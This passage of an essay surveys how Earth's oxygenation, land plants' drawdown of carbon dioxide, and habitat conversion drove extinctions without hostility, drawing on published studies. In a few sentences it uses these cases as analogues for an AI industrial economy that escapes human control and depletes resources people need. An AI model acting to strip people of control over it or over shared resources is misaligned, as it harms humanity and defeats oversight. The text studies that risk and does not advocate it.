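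The order alone does not prove that oxygen caused the ice. Warke and colleagues could not measure how much time passed between the two, and they offer the loss of methane only as their preferred explanation. That explanation also fits one ice age better than several. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode* (2026) describes oxygen levels as peaking between glaciations, so if oxygen had removed most of the methane, something else must have kept those periods warm.

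Gumsley and colleagues (2017), in *Timing and tempo of the Great Oxidation Event*, argue that huge volcanic eruptions helped both to start and to end the glaciations. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* (2025) counts at least three global ice ages, possibly four, and calls their causal link to oxygen "obscure".

Death from this cold would count as depletion, like the suffocation of fish after an algal bloom, because restoring the methane would prevent it. Oxygen could therefore kill by depletion as well as by poisoning.

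### The mass extinction claim

A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of all species in a geologically short time. Nobody has counted the species alive before and after oxygen rose. Researchers cannot simply dig up fossils to learn what was living two billion years ago (Stanford News, 2019). Microbes seldom fossilise, and when they do, the fossil is a simple sphere or thread that rarely shows whether oxygen would have killed the microbe.

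Other kinds of evidence could help, but each has gaps. Fats from cell membranes can identify groups of microbes, but heat has destroyed them in most rocks this old, and younger oil can contaminate the samples. Isotopes can show that an activity such as producing methane became less common, though not how many species did it. The genomes of living microbes preserve traces of their ancestors, but groups that died out left no descendants whose genomes could be studied.

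In a 2023 preprint, Davín and colleagues used genomes to work out when bacteria adapted to oxygen. They trained software on 3,184 living species to predict from a bacterium's genes whether it can grow in oxygen, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They then built a family tree from 1,007 genomes, estimated which genes the ancestors had, and used the software to predict which ancestors could grow in oxygen.

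According to the published version, most major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes and adapted to oxygen after the event. This is evidence against the most extreme account, in which oxygen killed nearly every lineage not already adapted to it. The published version does not estimate how many other lineages died out.

The dates partly reflect an assumption. Bacteria have so few useful fossils that Davín and colleagues used the event itself to date the tree, assuming that bacteria were less likely, though not impossibly so, to have adapted to oxygen before it. This made the major groups 380 million years younger on average. They checked the result against the histories of 4,731 gene families, since bacteria can pass genes to one another only if they are alive at the same time. The tree that included the assumption fitted those histories best. But Philip Hugenholtz, one of the researchers,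 told The Scientist, in *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth’s Oxygen Boom*, that he would like to see the study repeated with more data.

The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* adds that bacteria able to live with oxygen diversified faster than anaerobes after the event. Heavy losses among the anaerobes could explain the difference, but it could also have arisen without any extinction, because respiration with oxygen yields far more energy from the same food.

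#### A later fall in productivity

The study by Hodgskiss and colleagues, which people sometimes cite as evidence of mass poisoning, concerns a much later fall in productivity, the rate at which living things build organic matter. The evidence comes from barite, a sulphate mineral, on the Belcher Islands in Canada. Reactions involving ozone leave the oxygen in the air slightly short of the isotope oxygen-17. Photosynthesis reduces this shortage by adding oxygen that doesn't have it. Some oxygen from the air ends up in sulphate minerals, so a large shortage in them suggests that there was little photosynthesis.

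The shortage in the barite was several times larger than in sulphates from the oxidation event itself. To calculate productivity from this shortage, Hodgskiss and colleagues had to estimate how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air contained. Productivity fell by more than 80% even if oxygen levels stayed the same, and it may have fallen nearly 200-fold if oxygen dropped steeply. The researchers think a tenfold fall, from about 60% of the modern level to 6%, is more likely than either extreme.

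Hodgskiss and colleagues date the low productivity to about 2,018 million years ago, some 400 million years after oxygen began to build up. That date assumes the sulphate came from older rocks beneath the barite. If it came from seawater when the barite's own layer formed, the low productivity dates from about 1,930 million years ago. Either date is far too late for the first exposure to oxygen to have been the cause. Hodgskiss and colleagues attribute the low productivity to a shortage of nutrients, most likely phosphorus. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018) argue in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity* that life stayed productive after the Great Oxidation Event because microbes could turn nitrogen gas into nutrients.

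Populations can shrink without disappearing, so we could not work out how many species died from a fall in productivity, even one of more than 80%. The table lists the measurements separately from the conclusions drawn from them.

| Question | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| When did oxygen build up? | Sulphur isotopes and the ages of rocks | Oxygen in the air, and how far recycled sulphur blurs the date |
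| Did oxygen cause an ice age? | Glacial debris above the change in sulphur | The loss of methane and its effect on temperature |
| When did bacteria adapt? | Genes and oxygen tolerance of living bacteria | Genes, oxygen tolerance and dates of their ancestors |
| Did productivity fall later? | Oxygen isotopes in sulphate minerals | The size of the fall and its cause |
| Did most species die? | No species counts | Deaths, from the effect of oxygen on living anaerobes |

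Oxygen probably killed enormous numbers of microbes and may well have driven some species extinct. The evidence cannot show whether the losses were large enough to count as a mass extinction.

### Where anaerobes survived

Anaerobes are still common in mud, swamps, deep sediments and the guts of animals. Davín and colleagues write that early anaerobes either retreated to places without oxygen or adapted to it. Animals did not appear until well over a billion years later, so anaerobes must have survived elsewhere before moving into their guts.

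Microbes that could not tolerate oxygen still had many places to live. According to *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans* (2026), oxygen reached the oceans late and unevenly, and much of the deep ocean may have remained without it until about 580 million years ago. Even under water that contains oxygen, coastal mud often has none below the top few millimetres, because oxygen seeps in slowly and microbes near the surface use it up before it reaches those below.

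A gas can therefore spread through the whole atmosphere without reaching every place where its victims live. This is only slightly reassuring for humans. A gram of mud can hold hundreds of millions of microbes along with their food supply, so a tiny refuge may be enough to preserve a microbial species. Humans would need a sealed space large enough for a lasting population, with clean air, food, power and spare parts for generations.

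### Ward's Medea hypothesis

In 2009 the palaeontologist Peter Ward included the oxidation event in a broader argument, the Medea hypothesis, which holds that life repeatedly damages the conditions it depends on. He named it after the mother in Greek myth who kills her children, and intended it as a reply to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the planet habitable.

Other possible examples of the same pattern include later snowball glaciations, extinctions linked to early land plants, and the release of hydrogen sulphide by bacteria during the mass extinction 252 million years ago. Ward also includes human-caused climate change. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs doesn't count, because living things did not cause it.

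A list of disasters can show that life sometimes harms itself, but not that it tends to. Showing a general tendency would also require counting the cases in which living things kept conditions stable or improved them. The oxidation event is partly such a case, since animals could not exist without oxygen. Life has also persisted for more than three and a half billion years. A defender of Ward could answer that observers exist only on planets where life survived, so our planet's record makes life look safer than it is.

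Non-hostile extinction does not depend on Ward being right, because a single case would be enough.

### Comparing early oxygen with industrial waste

On the early Earth, the oxygen level in the air would have been a poor warning sign, because it stayed close to zero while the sinks absorbed oxygen as fast as it was produced. The same could be true of an industrial waste. Regulators would need to measure how much waste is in the air and also compare emissions with the remaining capacity of the sinks.

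A producer that tolerates its own waste may still suffer from the changes the waste causes. Cyanobacteria could tolerate oxygen, but they needed light and liquid water, and a global ice age would have left them little of either. Some survived, and any harm from the cold came too late to stop oxygen from building up.

The two cases differ most in speed. Oxygen rose ten-thousandfold, or about 13 doublings, between the disappearance of the sulphur signal and the time oxygen reached 1% of its present level. Researchers disagree about how long this rise took, but the whole event lasted nearly 400 million years, and Davín and colleagues find that bacteria spread the genes for living with oxygen over hundreds of millions of years. If an industrial waste in the air doubled every year, it would increase by the same factor in about 13 years, far too quickly for humans to evolve any tolerance.

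Unlike the microbes, people can predict a build-up of waste and fit filters or shut down the source, provided they still control it. In Critch's story, they have lost that control by the end.

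## Depletion of a shared input: land plants and carbon dioxide

Plants take in carbon dioxide to grow, and since they reached land about 470 million years ago they have helped make it much scarcer. A large enough fall could starve other plants, or cool the climate enough to kill animals. The Earth may once have come close to freezing over as carbon dioxide fell, but nobody has shown that any species died out because it had too little carbon dioxide to grow. The best-supported link between land plants and a mass extinction involves a different input, the oxygen dissolved in seawater.

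### How plants lower carbon dioxide

A growing plant turns carbon dioxide into wood and leaves, but microbes return nearly all of it to the air when the plant rots. Plants can lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air for millions of years only by speeding up the chemical breakdown of rock or by leaving remains that mud covers before they can rot.

Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes a weak acid, which slowly dissolves the silicate minerals in rocks such as granite and basalt. For the simplest calcium silicate, the reaction is

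CaSiO₃ + 2CO₂ + H₂O → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + SiO₂

Rivers carry the calcium and bicarbonate to the sea, where they form limestone:

Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + CO₂ + H₂O

Forming the limestone releases one of the two molecules of carbon dioxide and leaves the other in the rock. Plants speed up this weathering because their roots break rock into smaller pieces and, together with the fungi living on them, release acids that free nutrients from minerals.

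Volcanoes keep adding carbon dioxide, which limits how far the level can fall. If they add an amount *S* each year and weathering removes a fraction *k* of what is in the air, the level settles at *S*/*k*, where removal matches supply. If plants double *k*, the level settles at half what it was. Real weathering does not follow this formula exactly, but it slows in a colder, drier climate, so the level still settles. *Future climate forcing potentially without precedent in the last 420 million years* adds that this feedback works only if movements of the Earth's crust keep exposing fresh rock.

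The burial of dead plants removes carbon from the air without any reaction with rock. In the swamps of the Carboniferous period, which ended 299 million years ago, dead plants piled up faster than they rotted and eventually became coal.

### Carbon dioxide before forests

According to the older account, the air held about ten times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level of 280 parts per million (ppm) until forests appeared some 385 million years ago and brought it down to nearly modern levels. Dahl, Harding and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Low atmospheric CO2 levels before the rise of forested ecosystems*. They estimated carbon dioxide levels from the size and number of pores in fossil leaves and from carbon isotopes, which indicate how much of the gas reached the inside of the leaf.

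To check the method, the researchers grew two living species of lycophyte, the group that includes clubmosses, in a greenhouse for about eight years. The greenhouse air held about 448 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the method gave 407 ppm for one species and 545 ppm for the other. They then applied it to 66 fossil lycophytes between 410 and 380 million years old. The results ranged from 525 to 715 ppm, only two to two and a half times the pre-industrial level, and each was uncertain by about 100 ppm.

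If that is right, forests removed a few hundred ppm at most. Dahl and colleagues think smaller plants with shallow roots had already caused most of the decline. In their model, carbon dioxide falls from about 2,500 to 500 ppm over about 30 million years as these plants spread. However, they built strong weathering by early plants into the model, so the result shows that the idea is workable but is not independent evidence for it.

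The starting level is even less certain. Estimates for about 445 million years ago range from 400 to 700 ppm, based on the chemical remains of marine algae, to roughly 4,800 ppm, based on a mineral from an ancient soil. If the higher estimate is right, carbon dioxide fell steeply before there were any forests, but if the lower one is right, it may hardly have fallen at all.

### Moss and the Ordovician ice ages

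The Ordovician period ended 444 million years ago, after a gradual cooling that led to a series of ice ages. In 2012, Tim Lenton and colleagues proposed that the ancestors of mosses had helped cause these ice ages. The University of Exeter's *First plants caused ice ages* describes their experiment, which compared the weathering of rocks with and without living moss in incubators over three months. The moss increased the release of calcium and magnesium from the rocks by up to about five times.

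The team then added plants to a model of the Ordovician Earth. Faster weathering of calcium and magnesium cooled the planet by about 5 °C. Phosphorus and iron from the rocks also fertilised marine life, which buried more carbon and cooled the planet by another two or three degrees.

Quirk, Leake and colleagues (2015), in *Constraining the role of early land plants in Palaeozoic weathering*, doubt that early plants had such a large effect. They point out that the oldest definite moss fossils are only 330 million years old, and that mosses lack the fungal partners early land plants had. They grew liverworts, which have such partners, above buried bags of crushed basalt for a year. The liverworts increased the release of calcium by 2.5 to 7 times, at least as much as the moss had in the experiment by Lenton's team. But they increased the release of phosphorus by at most 13 times, compared with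 58 times for the moss. Quirk and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the moss's phosphorus content, which Lenton's team had assumed rather than measured.

Weathering also depends on how deep plants and their fungi reach. Liverworts and their fungi reach about 10 centimetres into the ground, while tree roots typically reach about 75. Allowing for this difference, Quirk and colleagues estimate that early plants were probably at least ten times less effective than trees at weathering a given area of land.

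Porada, Lenton and colleagues (2016), in *High potential for weathering and climate effects of non-vascular vegetation*, calculated that to get the phosphorus they needed, early mosses and lichens would have had to dissolve 2.8 cubic kilometres of rock a year, about three times the amount that weathers worldwide today. This assumes that they recycled phosphorus only a tenth as well as modern ecosystems do. With modern recycling, which Porada and colleagues consider unlikely, the figure drops to 0.34 cubic kilometres.

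These results make it plausible that early plants contributed to the cooling, but how much they contributed depends on rooting depth and recycling, which fossils barely record. Many marine species died out around the time of the ice ages. If the cold killed them and plants caused the cold, that would count as depletion. But the University of Exeter also raises the possibility that the extra nutrients killed them.

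### The late Devonian extinctions

The leading plant-based explanation of the late Devonian mass extinction, which eliminated around 40% of marine families about 372 million years ago, is that land plants caused nutrients to wash into the sea. Algeo and Scheckler set out this explanation in 1998, and *Enhanced terrestrial nutrient release during the Devonian emergence and expansion of forests* (Smart, Filippelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how it would have worked. Trees with deep, complex roots, such as *Archaeopteris*, which grew up to 30 metres tall, spread into the interiors of continents, where the rock still held most of its phosphorus. Their roots released the phosphorus, and rivers carried it to the sea, where it caused algae to bloom. The algae then rotted, which used up the oxygen in the water.

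Smart and colleagues looked for this phosphorus in old lake and river sediments at five sites in Scotland, Orkney and East Greenland. They avoided marine sediments because a loss of oxygen changes how phosphorus moves through the sea, which makes their record harder to interpret. The land lost phosphorus as early trees appeared, and the sediments at each site date from around the time of at least one Devonian extinction.

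The Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* acknowledges that the sites all lie on one ancient continent. *Land plant radiation and its linkages to global marine anoxia* (2023), a conference abstract, reports similar pulses at sites that were then near the pole. It is also unclear whether the pulses were large enough. Phosphorus stays in the modern ocean for only 20,000 to 50,000 years, so a short pulse would soon have faded. In Greenland, the largest pulse came late in the extinction's final stage, so trees may have made the crisis worse without starting it.

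Volcanoes are the main rival explanation. Three large volcanic regions, including the Viluy Traps in Siberia, erupted around the time of the extinction. Sediments from the extinction contain extra mercury, which volcanoes emit, although soil erosion can supply it too. Carbon dioxide from eruptions would have warmed the seas, and warm water holds less oxygen. Heavier rain would have washed more nutrients off the land. However, oxygen isotopes in fossils suggest the seas cooled before each of the extinction's two stages, which fits trees better than volcanoes. Both may have been involved, since a warmer, wetter climate after an eruption could have helped forests spread.

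Under the intervention test, the extinction counts as depletion whether trees or volcanoes triggered it, as does the death of fish suffocated by an algal bloom in a lake. The phosphorus itself did not poison the animals, but filtering it out of the rivers might have saved them, whereas adding carbon dioxide to the air would not have.

If the plant-based explanation is right, the trees caused a shortage of oxygen in the water. They took their own oxygen from the air, where it became more plentiful as mud buried the dead algae.

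### Coal and the risk of global ice

Most of the world's coal formed from plants that died around 300 million years ago. In *Formation of most of our coal brought Earth close to global glaciation*, Feulner (2017) used a climate model to find out how much carbon dioxide the Earth could have lost at that time without freezing over. The model included the continents of the period and a Sun about 2.5% dimmer than today's. At 40 ppm of carbon dioxide, the average temperature was −8.9 °C and part of the planet stayed free of ice, but at 35 ppm, the next level he tested, ice covered the whole planet.

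About 298 million years ago, carbon dioxide was at 100 ppm by one estimate, give or take 80. The bottom of that range is below the threshold for global glaciation, and Feulner calls the escape "surprisingly narrow". He thinks the cold, dry climate and the shortage of carbon dioxide slowed both plant growth and weathering, so the level stopped falling. Coal forests died back at about this time, and strontium isotopes in seawater suggest that weathering slowed.

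More recent evidence makes the danger look smaller. Jurikova, Garbelli and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid rise in atmospheric CO2 marked the end of the Late Palaeozoic*, used boron isotopes in fossil shells to estimate how acidic the sea was, and from that how much carbon dioxide was in the air. They put the lowest level at about 200 ppm, give or take 100, so even the bottom of the range is more than twice Feulner's threshold.

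Jurikova and colleagues also doubt that coal forests were the main cause of the low level, because the largest changes in the forests' extent came before and after the ice age. They suggest that new mountains exposed more rock to weathering, or that volcanoes released less carbon dioxide. *Phanerozoic icehouse climates as the result of multiple solid-Earth cooling mechanisms* likewise attributes most changes since plants colonised the land to the movement of continents. Plants probably contributed to the low level, but the near-freeze is weaker evidence of what they can do than the title of Feulner's paper suggests.

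### How little carbon dioxide plants need

Most plants, including wheat, rice and nearly all trees, are C3 plants, so called because the first stable molecule they make from carbon dioxide has three carbon atoms. They capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called Rubisco. Sometimes Rubisco binds oxygen instead, and the plant then loses carbon it had already captured. This happens more often as carbon dioxide becomes scarcer. At around 50 ppm in warm conditions, a C3 leaf loses as much carbon as it gains, and the plant cannot grow. This limit is lower in the cold and higher when the air contains more oxygen.

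C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco and can keep gaining carbon when the air contains less than 10 ppm of carbon dioxide. This takes energy, so C3 plants often grow better in cool or shady places, or when carbon dioxide is plentiful. The first C4 plants probably appeared around 30 million years ago, after a long fall in carbon dioxide. C4 grasses took over large parts of the tropics and subtropics between about eight and three million years ago, although fire and drier seasons also helped them.

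| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Significance |
|---|---|
| 525–715 | Estimates from just before and during the rise of forests |
| Over 420 | Today |
| 280 | Before industry |
| 180 | Lowest level in recent ice ages |
| 150 | Velvetleaf, a C3 weed, barely grows and sheds its flower buds |
| About 50 | Typical C3 plants stop growing in warm conditions |
| 35–40 | Threshold for global ice in Feulner's model |
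| Below 10 | C4 plants stop growing |

Many C3 plants grown at 180 ppm of carbon dioxide reach only about half the size they reach in today's air. Some plants therefore had little margin for survival during the ice ages, when carbon dioxide fell to about that level, but researchers have not traced any extinction to the shortage.

There are two older candidates. Dahl and colleagues calculate that some early plants with no living relatives took in carbon dioxide much more slowly than the lycophytes growing at the same time, with *Aglaophyton* at about a ninth of the lycophytes' rate. Slow uptake may have helped other plants displace *Aglaophyton*, but the air then held more carbon dioxide than it does now, so a shortage is an unlikely cause. The dieback of the coal forests is a better candidate. Feulner notes that their typical plants used water less efficiently when carbon dioxide was low,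 but the climate was also becoming drier, which could have killed them anyway.

A shortage of carbon dioxide can kill plants in a sealed box. If maize and soybeans share an airtight chamber under bright light, the maize lowers the carbon dioxide below the level soybeans need, and the soybeans wither and die.

### Tilman's R* rule

The ecologist David Tilman worked out a general rule for cases like the sealed chamber. Each species has a resource level, written *R\**, at which its growth just balances its losses. When several species compete for one limiting resource, the one with the lowest *R\** displaces the rest, because it keeps growing and depleting the resource after the others have begun to decline.

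Suppose two invented plants share a greenhouse that receives a steady trickle of carbon dioxide, and a gardener clears away dead leaves before they rot. Each plant's monthly growth rate is

growth = *μR*/(*K* + *R*) − *m*

Here *R* is the carbon dioxide level in ppm, *μ* is the fastest the plant could grow before losses, *K* is the level at which it grows half that fast, and *m* is its rate of loss. Growth is zero when

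*R\** = *mK*/(*μ* − *m*)

The fast plant has *μ* = 1, *K* = 300 and *m* = 0.25, which gives an *R\** of 100 ppm. The frugal plant has *μ* = 0.5, *K* = 60 and *m* = 0.2, which gives 40 ppm.

| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Fast plant, growth per month | Frugal plant, growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | +32% | +23% |
| 200 | +15% | +18% |
| 100 | 0 | +11% |
| 70 | −6% | +7% |
| 40 | −13% | 0 |

The fast plant leads at first. As both plants spread, carbon dioxide falls. The fast plant stops growing at 100 ppm, but the frugal plant keeps spreading until the level reaches 40 ppm. By then the fast plant is halving about every five months, and it eventually disappears.

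Doubling the inflow of carbon dioxide would save the fast plant only briefly, because the frugal plants would multiply until they had brought the level back down to 40 ppm. To save it permanently, someone would have to keep the level above 100 ppm however much the frugal plants consumed, or stop them from spreading. The same applies to replenishing any input that an expanding system uses.

Tilman and colleagues tested the rule on diatoms, algae with shells made of silica. When silica was the limiting nutrient, a species of *Synedra* replaced a species of *Asterionella* by lowering the silica below the level that *Asterionella* needed.

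The rule assumes a constant environment and a single limiting resource. If conditions keep changing, the fast plant may recover during each period of plenty. With two limiting resources, two species can coexist if each is limited mainly by a different one. The rule also assumes that the species do not poison each other and that grazers and diseases do not change the outcome. Few of these assumptions hold outdoors. Seasons change, and water, light or soil nutrients often limit plants more than carbon dioxide does, which helps explain why C4 plants have not displaced C3 plants everywhere.

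Most plants that lowered carbon dioxide in the past needed about as much of it as their neighbours did, so scarcity slowed them too. In the liverwort experiment, the grooves that fungi etched into minerals were 1.6 to 2.5 times smaller at 200 ppm than at higher levels. In Porada and colleagues' model, weathering also fell sharply as carbon dioxide did. Depletion usually slows the consumer before it can eliminate the others that depend on the input. The exception is a consumer that needs less of the input than the others do, like the maize in the sealed chamber. Devonian trees did not need the oxygen in seawater, so its loss did not slow them. An AI industrial economy could likewise deplete an input that only people need without being slowed by the loss.

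## Conversion of space: how habitat loss causes extinction

Conversion of space means taking over or remaking land that others live on. It is now the leading cause of decline among wild species, but rats, goats and other introduced animals caused many of the extinctions so far. Conversion also spares many generalists, which are species that, like humans, can live in a wide range of conditions.

### How clearing land kills

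When farmers clear nine-tenths of an island's forest, the birds in the cleared area immediately lose their food and nesting sites. Some fly to the trees that remain, but other birds already hold territories there. The remaining forest can feed only about a tenth of the original population, so if 1,000 pairs lived on the island before, about 100 are left.

A small population can die out through bad luck that a large one would survive. One storm may destroy every nest, or nearly all the chicks in a poor year may be male. Close relatives also mate more often, which makes inherited defects more common.

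Dividing the forest into isolated patches adds to the danger. Suppose the 100 pairs live in ten patches, with ten pairs in each. If the birds in one patch die, birds from another could resettle it, but many forest species will not cross open fields. Wind, heat and predators also enter a forest from its edges. If they reach 100 metres in, a square patch one kilometre wide keeps 64% of its area as undisturbed forest, and a patch 300 metres wide keeps only 11%.

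### Extinction debt

A species may survive for decades after losing the habitat it needs to last. Ecologists call such species an extinction debt. *Making parks make a difference* cites a definition of extinction debt as "time-delayed but deterministic extinction". It reports that most protected areas on land carry such a debt because they are too small, too isolated or damaged at the edges. Restoring the habitat in time can still save the species, so "deterministic" is a little strong.

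*Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) combined data from many places to estimate the half-life of the debt, the time it takes for half the doomed species to disappear. The half-life was longer in larger areas. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, it rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the habitat loss, so a hundred times as many individuals would make it about ten times as long.

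How long a species takes to die out after losing habitat also seems to depend on its lifespan. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compares 147 grassland remnants across Europe. The number of long-lived specialist plant species in each remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, so some of those species will probably die out there. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years.

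A slowdown in extinctions can be misleading for the same reason. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* presents a model in which habitat fragments typically lose many species quickly and then go on losing others for much longer. Fernández-Palacios (2021) adds in *Scientists' warning* that protecting threatened island species only postpones their extinction unless people restore enough of the lost habitat.

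### The species-area relation

Larger areas contain more species. Ecologists usually approximate the pattern with

*S* = *cA*^*z*

where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, and *c* and *z* are constants that depend on the region and the kind of organism. To predict the effect of habitat loss, they compare the number of species before and after. The constant *c* cancels out, which leaves

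fraction of species lost = 1 − (remaining area / original area)^*z*

With *z* = 0.25, a common choice, losing 90% of an area leaves 0.1^0.25, or 56%, of its species, and the other 44% die out. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites values of *z* from 0.2 to 0.8 for birds, ants and plants. Across that range, the same loss of area would eliminate between 37% and 84% of species.

| Area lost | Species lost, *z* = 0.2 | Species lost, *z* = 0.25 | Species lost, *z* = 0.8 |
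|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 16% | 43% |
| 90% | 37% | 44% | 84% |
| 99% | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 84% | 90% | 99.9% |

At *z* = 0.25, losing the first half of a habitat eliminates 16% of its species, and losing the rest eliminates the other 84%. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites Pimm and Raven's explanation that many widespread species also live in small areas within their range. Early clearing therefore causes few extinctions, and the number rises as people destroy the last remnants.

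Díaz, Settele and colleagues (2019) used the relation to estimate how many species will die out because of habitat loss that has already happened. They wrote *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report* for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on nature. They estimated that people had reduced the integrity of habitats on land by 30%, and concluded that about 9% of land species, more than 500,000, would die out unless people restored their habitats. The formula gives nearly the same figure, 8.5%, for a 30% loss of area at *z* = 0.25. The estimate of 500,000 is thus a prediction from the relation, and nobody has identified most of these species.

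### Whether the relation overstates extinction

Predictions made this way are almost always much higher than the number of extinctions observed. Extinction debt is one explanation. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell offered another in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). They argued that the curve describes how many more species are found as the sampled area grows, and that ecologists were wrong to reverse it to estimate how many are lost as habitat shrinks.

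Ecologists build the species-area curve by counting species in a small plot and then in larger ones. They count a species once the plot includes one individual, but clearing land eliminates the species only when its last individual dies, which usually requires clearing a larger area. Hubbell told Scientific American, in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that reading the curve backward to predict extinctions assumes "any loss of population, regardless of how small, commits a species to extinction".

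A hypothetical strip of forest 100 kilometres long, with a frog that lives only between kilometres 10 and 30, shows the difference. Ecologists survey the strip from the middle outwards and first find the frog when they have covered 40 kilometres. Read backwards, their curve predicts that the frog will be gone once loggers have cleared 60 kilometres and only 40 are left. But if the loggers also start in the middle and work outwards, the frog keeps some habitat until they have cleared 80 kilometres.

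The prediction is correct if the loggers start at both ends and work inwards, because they then destroy the last of the frog's habitat after exactly 60 kilometres. The backward reading can also predict extinction too late. Suppose a second frog lives only between kilometres 45 and 55. Loggers working outwards from the middle destroy its habitat after 10 kilometres, but the backward reading predicts that it will survive until almost no forest is left.

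Henrique Pereira and colleagues soon objected that the pattern of clearing could change the result. *He and Hubbell reply* rejected this argument but accepted another critic's point that habitat loss is only one of many causes of extinction. *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) then tested the effect of the pattern, using maps of where amphibians, birds and mammals live in nine large regions on four continents. It simulated clearing from the edges inwards, from the centre outwards, and in scattered pieces.

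Clearing inwards eliminated the most species, and scattered clearing the fewest. When land was cleared inwards, the share of amphibian species lost was almost as large as the share of land cleared. The direction of clearing mattered more than the average size of the species' ranges. Keil and colleagues concluded that "always" in He and Hubbell's title was wrong, because the backward method can overestimate or underestimate extinctions.

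He and Hubbell were still right that a single curve cannot predict extinctions without information about where the clearing happens. Real clearing usually combines patterns, since cities and mines spread outwards while farming or a rising sea may advance from the edges. The simulations also counted a species as lost only when its whole range had gone, so they left out extinction debt. That debt is likely to be large after scattered clearing, which leaves many small, isolated populations.

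### Rankings of the causes of decline

Díaz and colleagues ranked five direct causes of the decline of nature since 1970. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. The first two accounted for more than half of the total impact.

The ranking came from a review of published studies. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) later analysed those studies statistically in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*. They found 45,162 possibly relevant studies, screened the titles and abstracts of 3,822, read 575 in full and used 163. Each of the 163 compared at least two of the five causes; otherwise a cause could have ranked high just because more researchers had studied it.

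Jaureguiberry and colleagues scored each comparison. When a study found that land use did more damage than pollution, land use got one point and pollution got none, and a tie gave each half a point. They gave more weight to studies of larger areas, so a global comparison counted fifteen times as much as a local one. They then added up the points and resampled the studies 10,000 times to test how stable the ranking was.

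Land and sea use again came first and direct exploitation second. The overall gap between them was not statistically significant, though the gap on land was. Pollution rose to third place, ahead of climate change. Both rankings draw on largely the same studies, so their agreement about the top two is weaker support than two independent reviews would give. In the sea, exploitation came first and climate change second, and in fresh water, land use came first and pollution second.

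Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order. The studies also covered far more vertebrates than plants or invertebrates, and relatively few came from Africa.

These categories only partly match the three routes. Land-use change is mostly conversion, and pollution is poisoning by waste. Direct exploitation falls outside non-hostile extinction, because hunters and fishers want the animals they kill. Depletion has no category of its own, and Díaz and colleagues count taking water from rivers as land-use change. The rankings are therefore good evidence that conversion does great harm, but we cannot use them to compare it with depletion.

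### The record of completed extinctions

Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where the most frequent cause was invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought (Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Habitat loss was the main cause on continents. Extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since become less frequent in several large groups.

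According to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025), nearly two-thirds of the 912 extinct species had lived on islands, almost a quarter of those in the Hawaiian islands. Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found a similar pattern among genera, which are groups of closely related species. Of 102 extinct genera, 76% had lived only on islands, though islands are home to about 20% of plant and animal species.

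Fernández-Palacios explains that island species are vulnerable because many evolved without predators and lost their defences. A flightless bird that nests on the ground, for example, has little chance against rats.

Estimates of how often invasive species contribute to extinctions vary widely. Blackburn (2019) lists alien species as a contributing cause in 33% of animal extinctions and 25% of plant extinctions. *IPBES report invasive species as one of main causes of extinction*, a summary of a later assessment, reports that they contributed to 60% of extinctions but were the only cause of 16%. Many extinctions have several causes, as when farmers clear most of a forest and rats then eat a species' last eggs.

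| Cause | Díaz and colleagues: decline since 1970 | Jaureguiberry and colleagues: recent decline | Saban and Wiens: extinctions over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and sea use | First | First | Main cause on continents |
| Direct exploitation | Second | Second | Smaller role |
| Climate change | Third | Below pollution | No increase found in the last 200 years |
| Pollution | Fourth | Third | Smaller role |
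| Invasive species | Fifth | Well below the top two | Main cause on islands |

Timing explains part of the difference between the rankings and the record. Half of the time series behind Jaureguiberry and colleagues' ranking began in 1983 or later, long after island extinctions peaked. Many of the most vulnerable island species had already gone extinct by then. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from invasive species have declined.

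The rankings also measure decline rather than extinction. A forest that loses half its birds has declined badly even if every species survives. On a continent, a species that loses most of its range may persist in remnants for a long time, so it appears in the rankings but not in the extinction record. Some continental extinctions may also have gone unnoticed, since specialists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known species.

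Introduced predators also reach places that farming does not. Rats spread over a whole island and find the nests in the last patch of forest that farmers have not cleared. This may be one reason why invasive species have completed so many extinctions, even though land use has caused more of the decline.

### Why generalists survive conversion

When a forest is cleared, some of its species can still feed and breed in the fields that replace it, as *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* notes. The ordinary species-area relation treats all converted land as useless. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* is about a version that also counts converted land, according to how well each group of species can use it.

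Suppose one group of birds can use farmland half as well as forest. After farmers clear 90% of the forest, these birds have the equivalent of 10% + (0.5 × 90%), or 55%, of their original habitat. At *z* = 0.25, about 14% of the species in the group die out, compared with 44% if they could live only in forest.

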